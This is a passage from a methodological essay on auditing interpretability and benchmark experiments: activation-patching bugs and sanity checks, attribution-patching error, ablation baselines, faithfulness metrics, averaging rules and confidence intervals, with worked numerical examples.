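In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe a similar failure in their own work. They were testing whether safety benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, by editing the questions and checking whether the scores changed only when they should. Changing a question's format, for instance, should have little effect on the score.

One of their edits set a new style for the answer labels in a field of the question's record. They updated the old code that turned records into prompts so that it would read this field, but the new scorer built its prompts in a separate file that ignored the field. When they compared edited and unedited prompts using the old code, only 0.2% of the formatting edits to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and 1.8% of those to BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, left the text unchanged. In the prompts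 the scorer actually used, none of the formatting edits changed the text for either benchmark. A reader who saw only the scores could have concluded that the models were insensitive to formatting.

While repairing this fault, the team introduced another. For ToxiGen, where the model classifies a text as toxic or not, the new scorer requested only the 50 most probable next tokens, which on most items included neither answer. The program then gave both answers a log-probability of minus infinity and chose the more common class by default, so the measured effects of formatting and paraphrasing were exactly zero. Li and colleagues noticed only when they looked at the log-probabilities behind the scores. By the end of the repairs, the verdict had changed for seven of their ten combinations of model and benchmark. This is one team's experience with two models, so it can't show how common such faults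 are.

They now propose that an audit should report the share of edits that leave the scorer's input unchanged, and should reject any test where that share reaches 20%, a threshold they call pragmatic. The same measurement makes sense for activation patching, where the runner can compare the tensor that enters the next layer with and without the patch and count how often the two are identical.

### Checks with known answers

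For some interventions, one can work out the result beforehand. They take minutes to run and need no new theory.

The simplest check is to patch a run with its own activations. This replaces each value with itself, so the logits should not change. If they do, the runner is probably inserting values at a different layer or position from the one where it saved them. But the faulty hook at the start of this section also passes this check, because it never changes anything.

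A stronger check copies the residual stream at all positions of one layer from a donor run. In a standard GPT-style model, the later layers have no other source of information about the prompt, so the output must equal the donor's. In the invented example with Mary and John, the clean prompt had a logit difference of 3.5 and the corrupted prompt had 0.0. Copying the whole stream from the corrupted run should give 0.0 at every layer. A result of 3.5 means the hook did nothing, and a result of 1.2 means it patched only some positions or used the wrong source. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens.

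| Check | Expected result | A fault that can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch a run with its own activations | Logits unchanged | A hook that does nothing |
| Copy all positions of the residual stream at one layer from a donor run | The donor's logits | Saving and patching at the same wrong layer |
| Patch one position, then compare the residual stream with the unpatched run | No difference before the named layer; at that layer, a difference only at the named position | A donor activation from the wrong prompt |
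| Count the hook's calls | One per hooked module per forward pass | A hook that runs but returns nothing |
| Disable the patch on purpose and repeat the donor check | The check fails | Any fault that the donor check misses |

A check for "unchanged" has to allow for rounding, since computers add numbers with limited precision. A sensible tolerance is far smaller than the smallest effect the paper reports.

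Counting hook calls is useful because hooks persist until someone removes them. With one hook on each of 12 layers, 20 batches should produce 240 calls. A larger number suggests that a hook from an earlier experiment is still attached and still patching. When a model generates text, the count rises with each new token. After the first pass, the hook usually receives only the newest token, so an instruction to patch position 5 no longer refers to the same place in the text. Marín reports that in recent versions of Transformers, requesting the hidden states installs the library's own hooks, which interacted with the patching hooks in an endless loop. Sometimes Python stopped the program, and at other times the run finished but silently produced NaN ("not a number") values.

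The last check in the table tests whether the donor check can detect a missing intervention. The auditor deletes the `return` line from a working hook and runs the donor check again. If it still passes, it was never checking the intervention, perhaps because it compares the donor's logits with themselves. Li and colleagues likewise ask that every repair be followed by a test that fails on the old, faulty code.

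### Near-full recovery at every layer

The donor check casts doubt on a result Marín published and gives some support to one Marín discarded. To find where models tell right answers from wrong ones, Marín ran each question with the wrong answer attached and replaced the residual stream at one layer with the stream from the run with the correct answer. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the correct answer's logit, and 0 means it had no effect.

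Average recovery was about 0 at every depth in LLaMA-2 13B and around 0.2 in Mistral 7B. In StableLM-2 1.6B, it was about 1.0 at every layer, including the first, and 1.38 on one group of questions. Marín excluded StableLM-2 as an artefact, arguing that a patch at the first layer can't supply an answer that later layers have yet to compute, and that recovery can't legitimately exceed 1. The proposed cause is a misaligned index. StableLM-2 stores its layers under a different name, and the code supposedly inserted nearly finished states at every depth. Marín has yet to rerun the model with corrected code. Patching StableLM-2 with its own activations would test the diagnosis, because a misaligned index would change the output.

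A correct patch should give a recovery of 1.0 at every layer here, even the first. The two runs contain the same question and differ only in the answer token at the end. In these models a token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the states for the question are identical in both runs. Copying the state of the answer token therefore makes the entire residual stream at that layer equal to the donor's, and the later layers compute exactly what they did in the donor run.

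By that standard, the results for LLaMA-2 and Mistral look the most suspicious, and they are the ones Marín kept. StableLM-2 is closer to the expected value but isn't right either, because an exact patch would give 1.0 on every question and its scores varied widely around their average. One possible explanation is that the runs included longer answers. The protocol calls for one-token answers, but the sample answers in the paper are whole sentences. With longer answers, even a correct patch on the last token alone could recover less than 1.

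Recovery above 1 is suspicious in Marín's experiment because the patch should reproduce the donor exactly. In other experiments, it can occur without a bug. In the IOI task, for example, restoring the heads that supply the name but not the heads that oppose it could push the logit difference above its normal value.

Marín takes the near-zero results as evidence against the simplest account, in which a single layer recalls the fact, but leaves the mechanism open. The results can't support even that conclusion until the patch passes the donor check. A patch that passes would give 1.0 at every layer, so it couldn't show which layer matters. The experiment would need to patch something narrower, such as the output of one MLP.

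### Comparing approximate and exact patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which takes a lot of compute in large models. Many researchers therefore use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes, by the difference between the original activation and its replacement. With this method, the runner reports estimated effects of interventions it never performs.

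Attribution patching's estimate is exact only if the output changes in a straight line. Suppose the output is a² and the patch raises a from 1 to 2. The true effect is 4 − 1 = 3. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × 1 = 2 and underestimates the effect by a third.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest exact effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. The lowest error was for Gemma-2-2B on a number-comparison task, and the highest was for Pythia-410M on factual recall. For GPT-2 on the IOI task, the error was 18%, but attribution patching still found 95% of the top 20 heads. The heads it misjudged include 4.11, which passes information about each token to the next one. Exact patching ranked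 this head 7th, and attribution patching ranked it 27th, with an estimate 4.4 times too small.

Zhang and Wang also propose a way to predict which estimates are bad. They calculate the curvature of the output along the direction of the patch and divide the resulting correction by the original estimate. In the a² example, the correction is 1 and the estimate is 2, so the score is 0.5. Head 4.11 scored 1.32, well above their suggested threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. Adding the correction to the estimate usually reduces the error. For Pythia-410M on the IOI task, however, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five smaller steps reduced it to 18%.

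Exact patching on a sample is therefore still necessary, and the choice of sample matters. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), from a team that includes Zhang and Wang, finds that a few components account for most of the error and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. Averaging over more prompts won't remove this error, and a small random sample of heads could easily miss it. An auditor should patch the heads that the claim names, the heads near the cut-off, and some that the approximation ranked low, since checking only the top 20 would not have found head 4.11.

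If the two methods disagree, the cause may be curvature or a bug. Patching only part of the way can distinguish them. Moving a from 1 to 1.1 changes a² by 0.21, or 2.1 per unit, which is much closer to the gradient of 2 than the 3 from the full patch. Curvature error shrinks like this as the step gets smaller, until rounding error dominates. If the gap per unit stays the same, one of the two programs probably has the wrong layer, position or sign.

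## What is the measured effect compared with?

Even when a runner patches the right tensor, the patched run yields only one number. An effect is the difference between that number and a second one, and papers use "baseline" for at least five different sources of the second number.

| What "baseline" can mean | Question |
| --- | --- |
| The unmodified model | How much did the intervention change the output? |
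| The replacement value in an ablation | What did the intervention remove, and what did it insert instead? |
| A random component of equal size | Would removing any part this big have done as much? |
| A simpler method | Did the interpretability method find anything that a cheaper one would miss? |
| An untrained network | Does the finding depend on anything the model learned? |

A result can look strong against one baseline and weak against another. In the project on unanswerable questions that MechEvalAgent reviewed, the claimed circuit looked unimportant only when compared with random components, whose ablation had a larger effect.

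The unmodified model causes the least trouble, provided that the program loads that model's records. The replacement value causes the most, because it can determine the result and papers often describe it only briefly.

### Four ways to remove a component

Nobody can simply take a head out of a running model, because the later layers need some numbers where its output would be. To "remove" a head is to overwrite its output. Write A(x) for the output of component A on prompt x, and M(x; A = a) for what the model produces on x when the experimenter replaces that output with a. The common choices of a are:

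```
zero ablation       a = 0
mean ablation       a = E[ A(x′) ]    the average over a reference set of prompts x′
resample ablation   a = A(x′)         the value from one prompt x′ in the reference set
optimal ablation    a = the constant that minimises E[ L( M(x; A = a), M(x) ) ]
```

E is the average over prompts, and L is a loss that measures how far the ablated model's output is from the unmodified model's. Li and Janson proposed the last of the four in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) and found the constant by gradient descent.

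"Resample" is ambiguous, so someone reimplementing an experiment from that word alone could use the wrong kind of replacement value. Li and Janson use it to mean taking the value from an unrelated prompt for the same task. When the value comes from a matched prompt, such as the three-name version of the same IOI sentence, they call it "counterfactual ablation". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample ablation" for the matched version.

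### Two heads, worked through

Let d be Mary's logit minus John's, regardless of which name is correct. Suppose two heads add directly to d. The constant head always adds 2, while the switching head adds 1 when Mary is correct and subtracts 1 when John is. Both answers are equally common in the reference set, so the switching head's mean contribution is zero. The table gives the drop in d on a prompt where Mary is correct.

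| Ablation | Constant head | Switching head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 2.0 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Resample, from another Mary prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Resample, from a John prompt | 0 | 2 |
| Optimal (loss = squared change in d) | 0 | 1 |

The constant head looks twice as important as the switching head under zero ablation, but irrelevant under mean ablation. The code is working correctly in both cases. The constant head pushes d up by 2.0, but it carries no information about the prompt, so someone who wants to know how the model distinguishes Mary prompts from John prompts can ignore it. Miller and colleagues make the general point that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference set and keep whatever is constant.

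The drop of 2 for the switching head is larger than the head's whole contribution. One unit comes from losing the evidence for Mary, which Li and Janson call deletion, and the other from inserting evidence for John, which they call spoofing. They argue that a measure of importance should count only deletion.

No replacement that ignores the prompt does less total damage than optimal ablation. If a method picks the value a without using the prompt x, even at random, its expected loss is an average of the losses of the constants it might pick, so it can't be lower than the loss of the best constant. For the switching head, the best constant is 0, with a squared loss of 1. Resampling leaves d unchanged half the time and shifts it by 2 the other half, for an average squared loss of (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

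Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By their account, nearly nine tenths of the damage measured under zero ablation for a typical component comes from the zero itself. The choice of ablation also changes how components rank. The ranking under optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking under counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

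Mean ablation replaces the switching head's output with its mean, 0. The head only outputs +1 or −1, so the later layers never receive 0 in normal use and may respond to it oddly. Copying a value from a real prompt avoids this problem, although that value may still conflict with the other heads' outputs on the current prompt.

### A reference set that contains the answer

Suppose a program sorts the prompts by answer, splits them into batches and replaces a head's output with its mean over the batch. In a batch where the answer is always Mary, the switching head outputs +1 on every prompt, so its mean is also +1 and the replacement changes nothing. The experimenter wrongly concludes that this head has no effect, even though it is the only one that distinguishes the two names.

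The error grows with the imbalance in the reference prompts. If a fraction p of them have the answer Mary, the head's mean is 2p − 1, and mean ablation on a Mary prompt lowers d by 2(1 − p).

| Share of reference prompts with the answer Mary | Mean output of the switching head | Measured drop in d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

Optimal ablation does not help if the experimenter fits the constant on the same batch, because the best constant for an all-Mary batch is also +1.

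Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over the three-name prompts, which have no right answer for a head to signal. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code, forcing most of the weights to be zero, and looked for the circuits behind simple tasks such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They froze every neuron outside the circuit at its mean over the whole pretraining distribution, not over the task prompts. A mean over the task prompts would preserve anything those prompts all share, such as the fact that a closing quotation mark comes next. The pretraining mean removes most of that shared information, so a circuit that passes the test has to compute more of the answer itself. Both Wang's and Gao's choices are defensible, but it makes little sense to compare the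 sizes of two circuits if one team used Wang's kind of mean and the other used Gao's.

### How the score of one circuit moved

The IOI circuit's 87% was a well-known faithfulness score when Miller and colleagues took it apart in 2024. They list six choices that define an ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the model (layers, heads or neurons)
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
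- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Among seven earlier papers, they found no two that had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues ablated nodes (whole head outputs) and kept each circuit head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. They replaced each ablated output with its mean over about seven three-name prompts per sentence template. Miller and colleagues later kept the circuit fixed and varied the test.

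| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's faithfulness |
| --- | --- |
| Ablate edges (single connections between components) instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of taking the mean | Lower; statistically significant for nodes, not for edges |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Steadily higher |
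| Use prompts in the order John, Mary, John instead of Mary, John, John | Higher |

The score also depended on whether the code averaged before or after dividing. Perhaps the most awkward result came from ablating edges at specific positions, because this test best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described. The median score was well over 100%, so the circuit alone typically favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues think such a score would have made the original team much less confident and might have led them to include different connections.

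The original code computed the quantity that the paper described, so none of this was a coding error. The 87% figure depends on both the circuit and the test, so it would be a mistake to read it as a property of the circuit alone.

Even when a model's program is known, the choice of ablation can determine which connections count as part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues examined this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each token, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head receives the token positions through a connection from the input. The positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling replaces them with identical values and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the connection looks necessary. An earlier paper had scored three circuit-finding algorithms against the zero-ablation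 circuit, although all three used or approximated resampling, and they appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues adapted all three to work on edges and scored them against the resampling circuit, they made no mistakes.

They advise choosing the ablation to suit the question. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all should use zero ablation, and one who takes that behavior for granted should use mean ablation. Li and Janson's figures are a reason for caution about using zero ablation here, since much of the damage it causes may be unrelated to the information it removes.

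### Does the choice change conclusions?

Sometimes the choice of replacement value doesn't change the result, so it needs no defense. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples to answer addition problems with the sum plus one. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra one cut accuracy on this task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each prompt.

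Smaller effects are more sensitive to the choice of ablation. Makou and colleagues extracted circuits using tokens of different frequency and found that a circuit did slightly better on the kind of tokens that had produced it. This advantage was statistically significant in all five models under resample ablation (p ≤ 0.028), but in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed direction. They concluded that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from specialised circuits. The mean-ablation test is weaker evidence than it appears for the three larger models, because the shared core of their circuits already scored almost zero.

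Changing the replacement values can also make a whole circuit fail. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections, tests its circuits with values from corrupted prompts. When the researchers switched to mean ablation, circuits for a task on Python documentation strings scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper therefore does not claim that its circuits work when all other activity is set to zero.

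### What MIB standardised

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, with four tasks and a fixed set of models. Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts, so two teams can't get different scores by pairing the prompts differently. The choice of counterfactual still defines the task. For example, if it swaps in a random name, the circuit only has to rank the right name above a random one.

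MIB also fixes the zero point of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. MIB first subtracts the score of the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated:

```
f = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) )
```

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the empty circuit. The two imaginary heads show why the subtraction matters. Suppose they make up the entire model, so that d = 2 + 1 = 3 on a Mary prompt. (This model would favour Mary on John prompts too, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

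| What the circuit keeps | d, zero ablation | d, mean ablation | Simple ratio, mean ablation | MIB's formula, mean ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Constant head | 2 | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Switching head | 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

With the simple ratio, an empty circuit scores 67%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the empty circuit's score in the same way and adds a second test, completeness, which ablates the circuit itself. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

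A researcher can raise almost any circuit's faithfulness by making it bigger, so MIB measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It summarises the curve in two ways. The area under the curve is largest for methods that find the components that help. The area between the curve and f = 1 is smallest for methods whose circuits behave like the model. Those circuits must also include components that push against the right answer, such as heads 10.7 and 11.10. Earlier papers often used "faithfulness" for both aims. MIB tests submissions on a private set with names and objects that appear in none of the public data.

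MIB scores every circuit with counterfactual ablation, and this choice affects which methods score best. For IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching on edges found circuits whose distance from the model was 0.03 when the search used counterfactual values, 0.28 when it used means and 0.29 when it used optimal constants (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues expected this because searching with counterfactual values resembles the test. The scores can be compared with one another, but they are not evidence that counterfactual ablation is the right choice for a different question.

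### Random parts of equal size

On the same measure, circuits that MIB built from random scores had a distance of 0.75, so even the mismatched searches did better than random. *Circuit Condensation* makes a similar comparison for removing a circuit. Median accuracy was 0.52 after removing all the edges of its IOI circuits, but 0.98 after removing the same number of random edges.

Beating random edges is weak evidence for a circuit, since most edges hardly matter for any one task. A stricter control uses random components from the same locations as the claimed ones, as Campregher and colleagues did when they strengthened random heads in the same layers. It also helps to test both keeping only the circuit and removing only the circuit, because the results can differ. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting models to languages with little data, compared its circuit with a set of heads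 labelled "near-zero". With everything else zeroed, the near-zero set preserved more of Llama-3B's accuracy than the circuit did in several languages, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper warns that high faithfulness under zero ablation can reflect redundancy or the absence of heads that normally interfere.

Random controls also favor the claimed head, because researchers usually choose it for having the largest effect, while the control head is a single random draw. Even if none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect, measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would typically make the largest measured effect about 0.26. A fair comparison repeats the selection. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this by treating the labels within each pair of examples as interchangeable and rerunning its whole selection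 procedure, to see how good the best heads look when the labels mean nothing. According to the paper, passing this test does not show that the chosen set is unique or as small as possible.

### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" regions, because they had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of locations at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods have the same problem when they find explanations in networks with random weights. Its proposed control is to run the full analysis on many random networks with the same architecture and calculate

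```
p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)
```

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05 if the trained network beats them all.

The paper tests this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance. But no layer did clearly better than it did in 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. Chance was the wrong comparison because a random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words are positive even when the model is untrained. The result does not prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and the gap between BERT and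 the random copies did widen in later layers.

With parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The third test examined whether Pythia-160m represents the location of places, and the researchers randomised the layers but kept the learned token embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while trained layers slightly improved it. By the last layers, the difference between trained and random layers was clear (about 25 standard deviations). The results therefore support a narrower finding, that the trained layers add some location information to what is largely present in the embeddings.

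Keeping the trained embeddings isolates what the later layers contribute, while randomising everything measures the effect of training as a whole. The paper calls even this comparison a low bar, since a method can pass it and still leave several incompatible explanations possible. The control also suits probes better than a claim like the one about head 9.9, because an untrained network has no preference for the right name that a circuit could explain.

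### A feature that predicted failure

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. Training one takes effort, so a natural control is to try the same task with the original activations. In MIB, researchers tried to locate a concept inside a model and then change it. When the concept was the answer to a grade-school science question, changing it in Gemma 2 2B had the predicted effect 70% of the time with autoencoder features and 82% with ordinary dimensions of the activation, averaged over layers.

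*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* shows how such controls can undermine an appealing explanation, in this case that GPT-2 small fails some IOI prompts because it confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names. The researchers looked for features that separated the 61 prompts the model got wrong from the 239 it got right. Feature 17,491, which automatic labelling associates with cryptographic keys, was about 56 times more active on the failures. It responded to the prompts in which someone hands over "the keys". The model failed 42 of those 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255.

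The researchers then removed the feature's contribution from the residual stream on the 45 prompts. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the 92.5% on the other prompts. Instead, it fell from 6.7% (three correct answers) to 4.4% (two). Zero is a reasonable replacement for the feature's activation here because the feature is nearly inactive on ordinary prompts.

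The simpler method, a classifier using the raw activations, predicted failures just as well as a classifier using the autoencoder's 100 best features. Their AUCs were 0.929 and 0.927. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random failure above a random success, and 0.5 is guessing. The single feature scored 0.839. The autoencoder made it easy to notice that the word "keys" was involved, but it contained no extra information about which prompts would fail.

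When the researchers generated new prompts with other random seeds, the model still failed at least 75% of the prompts about keys. Feature 17,491 was the strongest predictor only in the original run, out of five. The results therefore support the reported behaviour but not the proposed mechanism, although the ablation rules out only the simplest version of that mechanism. Several features respond to the same prompts, and the cause could be a group of them or something in an earlier layer. The scoring also counts any first word other than the correct name as a failure, so a model that continued "gave the keys to" with "the" would fail without having confused Mary and John.

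## Which examples were averaged, and how?

An experiment on 300 prompts produces 300 effects, and the paper usually reports one number. Suppose that a runner has correctly measured the logit difference on three prompts, in the full model and in a circuit. (The values are invented.)

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ full model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 75% |
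| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 300% |
| Mean | 2.03 | 1.60 | 150% |

Dividing the circuit's mean by the full model's mean gives 79%. Averaging the three ratios gives 150%, and their median is 75%. Using the same records and correct arithmetic, one paper could report that the circuit keeps 79% of the model's preference for the correct answer, and another that it exaggerates this preference by half.

### Why small denominators dominate

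Write mᵢ for the full model's logit difference on prompt i and cᵢ for the circuit's. The two means are:

```
mean of ratios = (1/n) Σ cᵢ/mᵢ
ratio of means = Σ cᵢ / Σ mᵢ = Σ wᵢ (cᵢ/mᵢ),   with wᵢ = mᵢ / Σ mⱼ
```

The ratio of means is therefore also an average of ratios, but it weights each prompt by the size of the model's own preference. Prompt 3, where the model hardly prefers either answer, gets a weight of 2% in the ratio of means and one third in the mean of ratios.

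If the circuit's value on prompt 3 were 0.0 instead of 0.3, the mean of ratios would drop from 150% to 50%, while the ratio of means would only drop from 79% to 74%. If instead the full model's value on that prompt were −0.1 rather than 0.1, the mean of ratios would be −50%. This sensitivity is why Miller and colleagues found that the order of averaging and dividing matters so much for the IOI circuit.

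Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied circuits that do well on average but very badly on some prompts. Their score for a prompt is |1 − ratio|, so 0 is perfect. They found that extreme scores tend to occur where the full model's response is weak, and they attribute these scores to the way the score is defined rather than to the circuits. The invented example shows the same pattern. Prompt 3 has the worst score (2.0, against 0.25 for the others), but the circuit is only 0.2 logits away from the model there, compared with 1.0 on prompt 1.

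The mean of ratios is still in use. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models do arithmetic and check it, defines faithfulness this way and adds 20 edges at a time until the score falls between 99% and 101%. This criterion is less strict than it looks. If the circuit's value on prompt 3 were 0.15, the mean of ratios would be exactly 100%, even though the circuit would recover only 75% on both prompts where the model has a clear preference.

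### Which rule fits which claim

The ratio of means is the right rule for a claim about how much of the model's total preference a circuit preserves across a dataset. It's a sensible default for faithfulness, although a few prompts with very large logit differences can dominate it. The mean of ratios is right when the claim is about the proportion preserved on each prompt, every prompt should count equally, and no denominator is close to zero. The median ratio describes a typical prompt, but it can miss failures on a large minority of prompts. For example, a circuit that preserves 75% on 60 prompts and nothing on the other 40 still has a median of 75%.

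None of the three rules reveals errors that cancel across prompts. Suppose the full model scores 2.0 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 0.0 on one and 4.0 on the other. All three rules give 100%, even though the circuit is off by 2.0 on both prompts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) avoids this by taking the absolute or squared difference on each prompt before averaging. The mean absolute difference in this example is 2.0, and it would be zero only if the circuit matched the model on every prompt. Averaging per-prompt differences this way is the better measure for the claim that a circuit behaves like the model.

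Cancellation can also hide a component's effect. The switching head from the last section adds zero on average to Mary's logit minus John's, although it helps on every prompt. Measuring the correct name's logit minus the wrong one's fixes this, because the head then contributes +1 on every prompt.

Pooling tasks can have a similar effect. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied sentences whose opening words suggest the wrong grammatical structure. Its circuit for one type of sentence had a faithfulness of 0.20. Its circuit for another had a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning its logit difference was more than three times the full model's. According to the paper, this score is so high probably because the circuit lacks many features that push the other way. Averaging the two scores would give 1.84, which doesn't describe either circuit.

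### What counts as one observation?

The unit of analysis is what the calculation treats as one observation. The choice of unit should depend on how broadly the claim is meant to apply.

| Unit | An interval over this unit covers |
| --- | --- |
| Token | Other tokens from the same texts |
| Prompt | New prompts from the same templates |
| Template | New wordings of the task |
| Seed (one training run from a random start) | Other models trained by the same recipe |
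| Model | Other models of the kind sampled |

The average can depend on whether each token or each text counts equally. If a 10-token text has an average loss of 1.0 per token and a 90-token text has 3.0, the mean over tokens is 2.8 and the mean over texts is 2.0. Code can also weight examples unequally by accident. A program that processes 100 prompts in batches of 32 ends with a batch of four. If it averages the batch means, each prompt in the last batch counts eight times as much as each prompt in the earlier batches.

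More often, the wrong unit leaves the average about right and makes it look too certain. The IOI prompts come from 15 sentence templates. With 100 prompts per template there would be 1,500 prompts, but those that share a template also share most of their words and may produce similar effects. If each group has k observations with correlation ρ, the group is worth this many independent ones:

```
k / (1 + (k − 1) ρ)
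```

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), a study of whether small models can repair their own faulty code, applied this formula to several tests of the same program. Three tests with a correlation of 0.777 were equivalent to only 1.175 independent tests. If the 1,500 IOI prompts had a correlation of just 0.1 (an invented figure), they would be equivalent to 138 independent prompts, and the true standard error would be 3.3 times the naive one.

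The usual way to get a reliable confidence interval is a bootstrap, which randomly resamples the data with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes two versions for grouped data. A cluster bootstrap draws whole groups and keeps everything in them. The more conservative hierarchical bootstrap draws groups and then resamples within each one.

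Grouping sometimes makes little difference. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, has 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling groups instead of comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, and the models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples. Grouping matters much more in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the responses to them. For one measurement, treating every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. Yet in one contrast, changing the unit moved the estimate by less than 3%, so a reader can't detect the wrong unit by checking whether the average looks plausible.

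A bootstrap can't make up for having very few groups. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a period in training when models prefer the wrong one of two names. It resamples templates first and items second, but most of its settings have only three template groups, so one resample in nine would consist of the same template three times. The paper acknowledges the problem and also reports intervals that group by item only. Fixing the problem would require more templates, rather than more prompts from the same three.

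Another reason to keep templates apart is that a circuit averaged over all of them may describe no individual prompt well. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) extracted a circuit for each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups depending on which name came first. Wu and colleagues did the same for subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The books on the table" with a plural verb. Their circuits also formed two groups of templates, with almost no overlap between the groups. The mechanisms could still be the same, since Makou and colleagues found a shared core in circuits whose connections looked different.

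### Examples that disappear

Prompts often drop out of an average unintentionally. A ratio with a zero denominator may become a missing value, which many averaging functions can skip. In the acronym project, a single line of code discarded all but the first 20 examples.

Deliberate exclusions also affect what a result shows. In the opening example, if prompt 3 is left out because the model has no clear preference there, all three rules give 75%. This is reasonable, but the claim then covers only prompts where the model has a clear preference. In the IOI experiment on "keys", dropping the prompts that GPT-2 small got wrong would have removed 42 of the 45 prompts about keys and nearly all the evidence about the failure.

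An exclusion is most dangerous when the intervention itself affects who drops out. Suppose that patching makes some of a model's answers unreadable:

| | Correct | Wrong | Unreadable | Correct among readable | Correct among all 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Patched model | 50 | 20 | 30 | 71% | 50% |

The patch seems to help if the program drops unreadable answers and to do harm if it keeps them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) states that it counts unreadable answers as incorrect. İşcan likewise records timeouts and unreadable programs as failures. This rule keeps the denominators equal, but it can make a model look weak when the answer-reading program is at fault, so a paper should also report how many answers were unreadable.

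One of İşcan's own experiments had unequal denominators. It compared a fixed sampling setting with a program that chose settings adaptively, and scored each task by its best attempt. The adaptive program seemed to gain 6.0 percentage points (p = 0.014), but it had 12 attempts per task, compared with 8 for the fixed setting. The best score rises with the number of attempts, and the adaptive program averaged 0.617 with four and 0.704 with eight. When both sides had eight, the gain was 2.2 points (p = 0.20), and İşcan withdrew the claim.

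### Ties counted as wins

The same study miscalculated AUC, the share of positive-negative pairs in which a classifier scores the positive example higher. A tied pair should count as half, as *JevCoder* (2026), another code-repair study, states, but İşcan's code counted it as a full win. Correcting this reduced the AUC from 0.597, slightly better than guessing, to 0.467, slightly worse.

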